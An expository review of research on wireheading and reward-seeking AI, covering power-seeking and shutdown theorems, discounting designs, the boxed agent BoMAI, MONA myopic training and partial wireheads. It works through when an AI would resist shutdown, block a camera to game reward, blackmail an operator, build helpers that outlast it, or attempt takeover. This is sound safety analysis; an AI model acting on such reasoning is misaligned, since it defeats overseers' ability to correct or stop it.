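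Later work relaxed some of the original assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results from perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) adds that as the amount of power at stake increases, more of an agent's possible settings lead it to seek power.

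### Do the theorems apply to a wirehead?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting goals in this way because an agent acts on the goals it has, and the behaviour of agents with rearranged goals may reveal little about it. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same theorems would predict that most agents choose to go there. If sophisticated agents would see that those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour.

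This is a strong objection to using the theorems when nobody knows an agent's goals. It doesn't apply to a wirehead, which avoids shutdown because it gets a reward of 1 a day while it runs and 0 afterwards. A wirehead might enter Dreamland if the reward there were high enough, but a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could unplug, so the wirehead would still have a reason to guard that computer.

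Thorstad has another objection that does apply to wireheads. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without permanently disempowering humanity, for instance by hiding or making itself useful. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A wirehead has little use for such options, but it still has to compare a takeover with easier ways to avoid shutdown. The break-even condition covers that comparison if V(before) is the value of the best alternative, such as successful hiding.

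Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. This assumption limits what they can show about agents in general, but it fits a reward-maximising wirehead well. Using a more general model, he finds that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more reliable when those agents have a good chance of near-absolute power. Steep discounting also protects people least in that situation, because an attempt with γ = 0.9 and no lost reward is worthwhile for the agent only when success is very likely.

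*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a result closer to the break-even calculation. Agents that meet certain conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up to do so. In the wirehead example, the amount of reward the agent will give up rises from less than a day's worth at γ = 0.9 to six and a half years' worth at γ = 0.999.

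*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the conditions behind Thornley's theorems. Two of them are that the agent plans by working backwards from the end, and that it is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button. Developers might try to break the second condition by training an AI to dislike interfering. But if the dislike works only through reward, a wirehead can cancel it, just as it could cancel a penalty for using energy. The discount factor might be harder to cancel, because it is part of how the agent compares plans. Thornley's result also shows a drawback of relying on the discount factor, which is that an agent too impatient to protect its button may be too impatient for many of the long tasks that people want AIs to do.

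## Whether a short-sighted agent would stay short-sighted

Steep discounting protects people only while the agent keeps discounting steeply. An agent that can edit its own software might lengthen its planning horizon or build a second agent that looks further ahead. Its developers might also lengthen its horizon to get more useful work out of it. Hyperbolic discounting is the riskiest of the usual designs because it gives an agent a reason to make its later self more patient.

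### Four designs

Designers can make an agent short-sighted in at least four ways. They can use exponential discounting, use hyperbolic discounting, give the agent a fixed horizon, or confine its reward to an episode. An agent with a fixed horizon counts every reward within a set period in full and ignores everything later. An episodic agent counts only the reward that arrives during the current episode, which is a bounded session of work. The table shows how much a reward of 1 is worth now to each kind of agent.

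| Design | 1 day away | 10 days away | 40 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per day | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.091 |
| Fixed horizon of 30 days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Episode ending tonight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent is *time-consistent* if it never changes its plans merely because time has passed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that this requires the relative weights the agent gives to future dates to stay the same as it ages. If it now values a reward on day 40 half as much as the same reward on day 30, it must still do so on day 29. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting is time-consistent.

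Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 10 now or 20 in ten days. It values the 20 at 7.0, so it takes the 10. Thirty days before the same choice, it values the 10 at 0.42 and the 20 at 0.30, so it already plans to take the 10. If it raised its γ to 0.99, the edited agent would wait for the 20. The present agent considers that the worse choice, so it has no reason to make the edit. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose discounting is very slightly inconsistent, perhaps because of rounding, loses very little by changing its plans.

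But an impatient agent has little reason to resist a change that takes effect later. Suppose someone offers the same agent a small reward today for permission to raise its γ in sixty days, just before it faces one such choice. The agent would lose about 3 at that point by making the worse choice, but it values that loss today at only 0.005. It should therefore accept a reward of 0.01. Steep discounting makes an agent care little about what it will later value, so Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine would have little influence on it.

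### Why a hyperbolic discounter might bind itself

With k = 0.25 per day, a hyperbolic discounter also takes 10 now over 20 in ten days, because it values the delayed 20 at 5.7. But when the 10 is thirty days away and the 20 is forty days away, it values them at 1.2 and 1.8, so it plans to wait for the 20. Once the 10 is less than six days away, the agent prefers it and abandons its plan.

An agent that can foresee this has a reason to act against its later self. Thirty days ahead, the agent in the example would give up as much as 0.64 to lock in the 20. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes two responses that Strotz identified. A "pre-committer" makes a plan at the start and binds itself to it. A "sophisticated" agent that can't or won't bind itself looks for a plan that its later selves will carry out.

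This matters for the hyperbolic wirehead that always preferred to start its takeover tomorrow. If it foresees that it will never start, it has to compare a binding commitment to start tomorrow with doing nothing. In the earlier example, the commitment was worth 8.41 and doing nothing was worth 4.65, assuming the takeover was certain to succeed. The wirehead might commit itself by launching a program it couldn't later stop, or by editing how it discounts.

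The edit would be dangerous because today's agent wants its later selves to keep the weights it now gives each future date. With k = 0.25, tomorrow gets 80% of the weight of today, day 31 gets 97% of the weight of day 30, and day 1,001 gets 99.9% of the weight of day 1,000. If the agent froze those weights, it would become steadily more patient. After a thousand days, it would weigh one day against the next as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.999 does.

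Simulated agents have shown both procrastination and growing patience. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), one hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take an immediate reward once more and then leave for a delayed one, but it never left. This happened at only one of the discount settings tested. Another agent used "power discounting", which makes the horizon grow with age. It ignored the delayed reward at first, then started collecting it and stayed far-sighted from then on.

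Developers can build hyperbolic agents with current methods. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues made a reinforcement learning agent that acts this way. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that an agent's use of hyperbolic discounting can be defined in several ways. A designer therefore has to specify more than the discounting parameter k, including whether the agent foresees that its preferences will reverse. An agent that doesn't foresee this will keep dropping its plans, while one that does may look for a way to commit itself to them.

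### Horizons that move and horizons that don't

A fixed horizon can move forward with the agent or end on a set date. A moving horizon leads to inconsistent plans. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and then take the 3/4.

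A wirehead with a moving 30-day horizon always has 30 days of reward to protect. It would refuse to give up two months of reward for a takeover, however secure its reward would be afterwards. It might accept a takeover that needed only a day, because it gives full weight to the other 29.

If this wirehead could edit itself, its edit would be safer than the hyperbolic agent's. It cares only about the next 30 days, so it would replace its moving horizon with a fixed end date, and tomorrow's version would care only about the 29 days that remain.

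An agent with a set end date is time-consistent, and its reasons to protect itself shrink as the date approaches. But its designers have to choose the date in advance, and an agent with a year left is far-sighted if a takeover takes only a month. They would also have to replace the agent or extend its life whenever they still needed one after that date. The agent places no value on anything that happens after its last day, so its design gives no reason to expect it to clean up whatever it has left running.

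### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines an episodic agent with a physical barrier. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

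The argument that BoMAI would have no use for power outside the room is short:

1. It chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and that ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the reward the agent cares about.
4. Nothing it could arrange outside would therefore raise that reward.

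BoMAI could still wirehead inside the room, perhaps by persuading the operator to type 1 every time, but it would gain nothing from an army outside. This makes it the strongest of the four designs against takeover, provided the agent really places no value on anything after the episode ends.

The main loophole, which resembles the problem with the magic box, is that the agent might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator types. It could then trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory. To prevent this, Cohen and his co-authors make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events outside. They prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory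 use, the agent will very probably settle on models in which outside events can't affect its reward.

The proof assumes that every accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a true model of the world. The evidence for this is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that long before the agent knew enough about the outside world to make plans there, it would have learned that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

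They also consider blackmail. Since BoMAI doesn't care what happens outside, it could threaten to cause damage there unless the operator gave it high reward. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But the operator would then have to throw away the work that people wanted from the agent.

BoMAI can't be built as described, because it would have to consider an enormous range of possible worlds in full detail. Cohen and colleagues prove that it would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place, and they expect it to do much better. But many valuable jobs require an agent to send messages, run programs or move things outside the room while it works, and for an agent doing those jobs, the second step of the argument no longer holds.

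### Helpers that outlast their maker

Even an agent that stays short-sighted might leave something far-sighted behind. In the 2019 debate about the Lebowski theorem, Donald Hobson imagined an AI whose only goal is to maximise the electric current in one of its own wires. If it looks far ahead, its best plan is to take over the universe and turn all the available energy into current. If it is short-sighted enough, it might immediately run a high voltage through itself and burn out.

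Hobson then supposed that the AI knew how to design AIs and could write programs on another computer before it could alter itself. It might build a second AI whose goal was to keep current flowing in the first one's wire. The second AI could pursue that goal without destroying itself. After the first AI had burned out, the second would retrieve the fried circuit boards from the trash and devote everything it could get to protecting and powering them.

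A short-sighted agent has no use for a guardian that will protect its reward in ten years, but it might build one if the guardian also brought it reward today. Telling the guardian to maintain the agent's reward is simpler than telling it to do so only until Friday. The agent gains nothing by adding the time limit, since it doesn't care what happens next week.

A short-sighted agent is more likely to build a patient helper if the helper takes little effort to create and is useful soon. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 wouldn't spend a month designing one, but it might copy an existing planning program if that took a minute and made its supply of reward more reliable the same afternoon. A hyperbolic discounter has an additional reason to build one, because the helper can carry out long plans that the agent would keep postponing. BoMAI has the least reason, since a helper outside the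 room couldn't affect the current episode.

Developers could reduce the danger by preventing a short-sighted agent from writing and running its own programs, or by making every program it starts stop when the episode ends. Either restriction would have to hold against an agent that gains from breaking it, and the first would rule out much of the work people want agents to do.

Hobson thought it would be hard to design an AI that harmlessly destroyed itself. He also doubted that success would help for long, because the developers would still know almost everything needed to build a superintelligence. He expected another attempt within weeks.

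### The discount factor in training

An agent that explicitly predicts future rewards and adds them up uses γ in that calculation before it acts. In many other systems, γ appears only in the training procedure, where it determines how much credit an action gets for the rewards that come after it. The trained network that developers then deploy need not contain anything that corresponds to γ.

Suppose a supervisor trains the fence-painting robot with γ = 0, scoring each day's work separately, and gives high scores for ordering paint that the robot will need next month. The robot might learn to pursue today's score or a well-painted fence next month. Either goal would lead it to order the paint, so the supervisor can't tell from the scores which one it learned. Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent's thinking without necessarily becoming its goal applies to time preferences too.

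Short-sighted training doesn't always prevent foresight. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, developers train language models to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals, even through short episodes, makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode. Short episodes alone are therefore weak evidence that a model is short-sighted.

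Some researchers who accept this still favour short-sighted training because they think it makes mistakes less dangerous. A small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic long plan score highest, which is much less likely when the mistake is in judging single actions. This claim is about what training encourages and doesn't establish what goals the trained model will have.

### MONA

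Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is the most developed attempt to get useful foresight from short-sighted training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later. If the agent disables a sensor on Monday and collects extra reward on Friday, training makes it more likely to disable the sensor again. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Any foresight the training encourages therefore comes from the overseer.

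Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It could still gain by fooling the overseer now, but it has no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward later. They tested the method in three settings.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) gives an example in which the test checks only that an empty list gives zero, and the code returns zero for everything. MONA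 produced lower measured scores but better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times.

In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications while a monitor checked its work, and then decided whether to approve them. Ordinary training, but not MONA, led the model to use information that it was supposed to leave out, without alerting the monitor.

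The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to wireheading because the agent interferes with a sensor. The agent moves boxes around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, earning the reward twice. A fully myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

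In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) compared published results from neural networks trained on this task. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge actions from examples. The best agent trained this way still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. An agent that can hardly do the task has few chances to cheat at it, so this result doesn't show that imperfect oversight is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might have improved the agents' performance or brought the cheating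 back.

MONA's main weakness is the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned in the loan task when they based approval on what happened after another model completed the job, because the agent learned to steer that model. To keep MONA's protection, overseers have to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

Filan, interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, asked why the method would prevent trivial tests. If trivial and thorough tests earn the same score, training doesn't discourage trivial ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher, as a human would. He expects the first steps of a long trick to look odd, and so to score slightly worse than honest work. This is plausible for blocking a camera, but less so for a wirehead's subtler defences, such as a backup generator,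 which an overseer could easily approve.

Filan also raised an objection from Richard Ngo, who has argued against myopic training. An overseer judging the first paragraph of a book has to imagine the rest. If the overseer can imagine a successful book without noticing that it would be propaganda for AI, a high score for the first paragraph rewards the start of a harmful long plan. MONA limits an agent to plans that the overseer approves of, but an overseer can approve of a plan without fully understanding it.

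A MONA agent might also happen to take the first step of a trick because that step scores well on its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, or guarantee that a trained model has no long-term aims from some other source. MONA would remove one common cause of far-sighted tampering in a future wirehead, but developers would still have to check what the model had learned.

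### The cost of a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low approval score, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. MONA can find the best possible strategy if the approval scores are perfect, and it does at least as well as a human expert if the scores are based on how well that expert would do from each position. It falls short when no overseer would recognise a good strategy.

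Developers can recover some of that loss by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead before relying on the approval score. Rewards beyond those steps then have no direct weight, whereas exponential discounting always gives them some. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisier approval scores needed longer horizons to perform well. Developers would therefore be most tempted to lengthen the horizon on tasks that their overseers judge badly, which are also the tasks on which the overseers are least likely to notice tampering.

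Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and correct most cheating in them. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems. A company that adopted MONA before its competitors would accept weaker performance to protect against a danger its customers might never see. If one company released a more capable product with a longer horizon, the others could come under pressure to follow.

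Cohen, Hutter and Osborne suggested in The Conversation in 2022 that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues developed this into a formal proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

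They want to prohibit such agents, not just test them, because a capable long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, so tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. This argument applies well to a far-sighted wirehead, which could behave perfectly until it was ready to secure its reward.

Deciding which agents the rule covers is difficult. A rule based on the discount factor or episode length used in training would miss a model that had learned to plan further ahead than its training required. A rule based on behaviour would depend on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they can take autonomously, since limits on training compute can miss planning that an agent does while it runs. These sequences would be easier to observe than a time preference, but a rule based on them would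 also cover many harmless agents and could miss a short-sighted agent that built a far-sighted helper in a single step.

### Wireheading as a safety device

Some people have proposed using wireheading to disable an AI that becomes too capable. A 2022 online post described a "wireheading trap", an action that is very hard for an AI below a certain level of ability, easy for one above it, and worth far more to the AI than anything else. The action should also have little effect on the rest of the world. The post's example was carving a rude message into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI with advanced enough technology would carve the message and be satisfied, so it would not attack humanity.

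The post's author worried that the AI might wipe out humanity so that nobody could stop it from reaching the trap. The AI might also waste all its time on hopeless attempts to reach the trap if it was too attractive. A commenter suggested letting the AI set its own reward to infinity and change its clock so that it believed infinite time had passed. Another commenter pointed out that an AI seeking long-term reward would have a reason to protect its infinite supply of reward.

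A better version rewards the AI only for springing the trap and then shutting itself down. How large that reward must be depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. A perfectly secure reward of 1 a day is worth 10 to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 10,000 to one with γ = 0.9999. The trap has to offer more than that in a single reward, and no finite reward is enough for an agent that doesn't discount. The trap therefore works best on an impatient agent, which already has the least reason to seize power. The AI must also have no other way to set its own reward, or it could give itself the same reward every day and stay switched on.

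A 2026 proposal for containment by "temporal decoupling" relies on the idea, discussed earlier, that an AI that can't represent a next moment has nothing to protect. It assumes that a capable AI will notice that a simulation under its own control supplies reward faster and more reliably than the outside world. The AI would then bring all its future reward into the present and lose any sense that one moment follows another. People could supposedly check for this by seeing whether the AI still responded to a series of inputs.

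The proposal's author admits that it doesn't work on existing computers, which have clocks but no experience of time to disrupt. Corrupting the clock would crash the system. Making the AI value the future less would leave it running in sequence as before, so the check would fail. Trapping it in a loop of high reward would give it something valuable to protect, and the author concedes that it might defend that reward aggressively.

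The check is also weak because an AI that ignores every input but continues to plan looks the same from outside as one that has lost the ability to plan. A far-sighted reward maximiser also wouldn't choose to enter the state, for the same reason that it wouldn't edit its own expectations. A sufficiently short-sighted agent might accept the change, or an agent might enter the state by accident, but developers can't rely on either to contain an AI that plans well.

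## What a partial wirehead would do

A partial wirehead has secured only some of what it wants. If it needs power to get the rest, it will take risks that a complete wirehead would refuse. If it also wants people to stay in control, it may pass up even a takeover that is certain to succeed.

### Four kinds of partial wirehead

A partial wirehead may control only one of several sources of reward, or wirehead only some of the time. It may have a single component that games its own score, or it may value reward alongside other goals.

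Suppose the fence-painting robot gets a reward of up to 1,000 a second from blue pixels and up to 1,000 from a supervisor's rating of the fence. It tapes a blue card over the lens and steers by a second camera. The pixel reward now stays at its maximum whatever the robot does, so the rating is the only reward its work can still change. It therefore keeps painting and hides the card so the supervisor won't take it away, and it could look like a good worker for years.

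If the robot makes the pixel program report a million, the rating becomes at most about 0.1% of its reward. It would then give up painting if that raised its chance of keeping the million by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Developers could instead require the AI to collect secret keys from several people before it gets any reward, an idea Byrnes mentions briefly in *Reward button alignment*. An AI that had captured too few keys would get no reward from them, so it would have a strong reason to go after the others.

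Another robot might put up the card every night and paint every day, much as some functional users keep heroin out of working hours. Its daytime plans matter most, because it can use the day to make sure it can keep putting up the card at night. If its desires change with experience, each night's reward also strengthens its desire for another, and it may start putting up the card during the day too.

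The robot's other goals can work against this. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. They change what their brains will find rewarding to match what they want when sober. A part-time wirehead could similarly throw away its tape.

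### When one component games its score

Even an agent that cares about the real world might wirehead if one part of it became much more capable than the rest. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Superintelligence and wireheading*. He divides an AI into five modules:

- I interprets evidence about the world.
- S suggests plans.
- P predicts what each plan would lead to.
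- V rates the predicted outcomes.
- D makes the final decision.

D's job is to pick the action that V rates highest. If D became very good at predicting V, it might choose actions that would lead V to give inflated ratings later, or even rewire V to do so. D would then have a reason to stop anyone from repairing V.

For example, V might rate each day by the square metres of fence painted, so that a day of painting scores 20 and a day spent rewiring V scores 0. If D chooses by today's rating, it paints. But suppose D has been trained to maximise its total rating over ten days. Painting every day would score 200, while spending the first day rewiring V to give a million a day would score nine million over the other nine. The designers may have meant to build a utility maximiser, but D now treats V's ratings as a reward.

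A commenter asked why anyone would train D on the goodness of future decisions rather than the present one. This is a good objection, because a D that chose by present ratings would leave V alone. Developers can therefore check which of the two a decision module is trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for later rewards, so a decision module trained that way could have the fault Armstrong describes.

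Armstrong also thought that S, P or I might manipulate the other modules to get more resources for its own calculations. The commenter replied that the AI would have to submit any such plan to V. That answer works only if S, P and I have no way to act except by proposing plans.

A module can also fail without gaming anything. With far more computing power, P might apply its rough model of a human to everything and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. The AI would then be useless but mostly harmless. If V's ratings became random while the other modules still worked well, the AI would competently pursue goals that nobody chose. Armstrong counts this as wireheading too, but the commenter would call it a general engineering problem.

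### Reward alongside another goal

The danger from mixed goals is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an agent scores its future as

U = 0.9R + 0.1G.

R is 1 if the agent keeps the reward it has secured and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the agent achieves some other goal, such as painting every fence in the country blue, and 0 otherwise. Assume G can be 1 only if R is 1, because people who took away the agent's reward would also stop its other projects.

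1. If the agent sits still, it keeps its reward with probability 99% and never achieves G. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.
2. If it pursues G, it has some probability r of ending up with both. Otherwise it gets neither, so its expected score is r × (0.9 + 0.1) = r.
3. It therefore accepts any plan with r above 89.1%.

A complete wirehead in the same position would accept a plan only if it gave more than a 99% chance of keeping the reward. The partial wirehead would accept a plan that lowered that chance by almost ten percentage points. It would therefore attempt a takeover with a 95% chance of success, which the complete wirehead would reject.

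In general, the threshold is (1 − w) × s, where w is the weight on G and s is the chance of keeping the reward by sitting still.

| Weight on G | Chance of success needed if s is 99% | Chance of success needed if s is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete wirehead) | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 89.1% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 25% |
| 1 (no interest in reward) | Any chance | Any chance |

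An agent that cared only about blue fences would try any plan with some chance of working. A partial wirehead is more cautious, because it could lose the reward it has secured. But it is less cautious than a complete wirehead, because it also has an ambitious goal.

The 99% also has to be the agent's chance of keeping its reward for the whole period it cares about. With a 1% daily risk of shutdown, the chance of keeping the reward for a year is only about 2.6%. An agent that needed to keep the reward for the whole year would accept any plan with more than about a 2.3% chance of success.

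Many plans don't endanger the reward, and when R is equally safe under every plan, the agent chooses by G alone. If it keeps R with probability 99% whether or not it pursues G, achieving G scores 0.99 and sitting still scores 0.891. It would make the same choice even if the weight on G were one in a million.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes nearly the same agent, an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and unwanted. If developers satisfy the easy motives, the AI acts almost as if it were wholly ambitious. But it still has a lot of reward to lose if they catch it, so it takes fewer risks than a purely ambitious AI would. The essay compares satisfying the easy motives to a government feeding people who are fundamentally opposed to it, which gives them more time to organise a rebellion.

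The thresholds change if G doesn't depend on R. For instance, a plan to release paint-spraying machines that nobody could recall might be certain to achieve G even if the agent lost its reward afterwards. The agent would then accept any such plan that kept R with a probability above about 87.9%. If sitting still would already bring half of G, the threshold would rise to about 93.4%, because the agent would have less to gain by acting.

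### Goals that hold a wirehead back

The other goal might also be one that a takeover would defeat. Let H be 1 if people stay in control and 0 if the agent seizes power, and suppose U = 0.9R + 0.1H. If the agent sits still, it scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 = 0.991. A takeover that was certain to succeed and made the reward perfectly safe would score only 0.9, so a fairly small concern for human control is enough to stop this agent.

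That restraint depends on the reward being fairly safe. If the chance of keeping it without a takeover fell below about 88.9%, a takeover that was certain to succeed would score higher. An announcement that people were about to switch the agent off could therefore lead it to take over. The exact goal matters too, because an agent that cared about people's welfare but not about whether they stayed in control might decide that they would be better off under its rule.

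A partial wirehead can also pursue its helpful goals better when its reward is secure. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-seeking AI with a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls its food but is much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found spilled food. A fed dog that likes its trainer may be more helpful in both situations. Similarly, an AI that mostly wanted to help, and cheated only to get high scores, might do better work once it was sure of getting them.

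Helpful goals may have a slight advantage over harmful ones here. An AI loses its supply of reward if people catch it undermining them, which is more likely if it seeks power than if it helps them. This advantage disappears if the AI can hide its power-seeking well.

Partial wireheading can also have visible effects. A robot that spends half of each day behind a card leaves half the fence bare, so its supervisor can find the fault while the robot is still weak. Satisfying an AI's wish for reward removes some of these early warnings. Developers might also see that a wish for reward could explain some odd behaviour, and stop looking for a worse explanation.

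A wirehead with several goals may also be less effective. Reinforcement learning may have tuned its motives to work together, so that the wish for reward kept the AI trying even after, for example, its code had failed ten times. Once that wish is satisfied, the AI might give up earlier on everything else, including its plans to gain power.

It is unclear whether the goals that restrain a partial wirehead would last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says an AI's desires about outcomes could eventually squash its desires to be honest and helpful. He thinks a useful AI needs both kinds of desire. *Foom and Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* sets out a similar "Internal Competition Argument", in which an agent with mixed motives reflects on them and ends up caring only about outcomes.

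One plausible reason is that an agent that wants a blue country has a motive to get rid of any scruple that slows the painting, while a scruple against lying may give it no motive to get rid of the wish for blue fences. But an honest agent might also refuse to make itself dishonest, so the argument is a reason for concern but not proof that restraint must fail.

### Why mixed motives may be the ordinary case

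Training seldom gives an agent only one thing to want. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. His argument has four steps:

1. While the AI puts trash away, it is probably thinking about trash and cans, not about the button.
2. The button press strengthens the thinking that led to it, so the AI comes to want the trash put away.
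3. Later the AI learns what the button does. It predicts that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button again and to stop caring about trash.
4. It wants the trash put away, so it leaves the button alone.

Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who pursue that above all else. If the agent's target is also the only red object in its world, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

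Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will end up maximising reward. Turner thinks their conditions fail in the real world, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He compares keeping the button away from an AI that doesn't yet understand it to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

Turner still predicted that capable agents would have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", which would make them partial wireheads. He thinks people are like this too. He expects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

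An AI that trains on many different tasks could have a stronger wish for reward. Turner notes that solving mazes and writing sonnets could both strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. He also said he had not yet analysed language models. The first step of his argument is weaker for them, because they train on text about reward before anyone trains them with reward.

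Reviewers have accepted Turner's basic point more readily than his prediction. Olli Järviniemi wrote a review ranking the essay among the best of its year, withdrew the review, and then restored it with a clarification. He agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but he thinks some kinds of reward-seeking are very likely and isn't sure how strategic they will become. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also disagreed with Turner after a workshop talk. A commenter suggested that they might have been discussing different things, since training can search for whatever gets the most reward and still produce an agent that pursues something else.

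Much of this dispute is about how much weight a mixed agent gives to reward. Turner expects a small weight, and his critics expect a larger one. A small weight is not automatically safer, since in the blue-fence example the agents with less interest in reward were the ones willing to gamble on a takeover. Turner's view is reassuring only if the agent's other goals are good.

Agents that explicitly plan by predicted reward, which Turner's argument doesn't cover, could be complete wireheads from the start.

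### Why people game some rewards and not others

People exploit some of their own rewards. They drink diet cola, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yet most people don't look for ways to stop caring about their friends, even if caring less would spare them some distress.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains this by distinguishing two kinds of learning. One teaches an agent facts about the world, and the other adjusts its desires to fit the rewards it receives. The longer the second kind continues, the more closely the desires match the reward, including any errors in it. Enough of this adjustment pushes the agent towards wireheading, but a desire can survive if something stops the process.

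An agent can sometimes prevent its desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He knows that nicotine would reward him, but that knowledge doesn't change his desires unless he tries it. An AI could avoid experiences in the same way, or edit its software so that its desires stopped changing. Developers would welcome this if the AI's desires were good, but would have trouble correcting bad ones.

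Compassion seems to work differently. Byrnes imagines Omega, an all-powerful being, offering him a series of bargains. In the first, a distant alien gets a speck of dust in its eye and 100,000 people escape HIV. By the tenth day, Omega offers to vaporise a planet of billions in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. Byrnes would accept the first bargain and refuse the last, even though nobody would ever find out.

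He contrasts this with an AI whose reward depends only on what people can observe. If the AI breaks a small rule and nobody notices, it gets its reward and learns that it can benefit from breaking rules. It may then go on to do worse things. Byrnes would not escalate in this way, because the thought of the suffering aliens is itself unpleasant to him.

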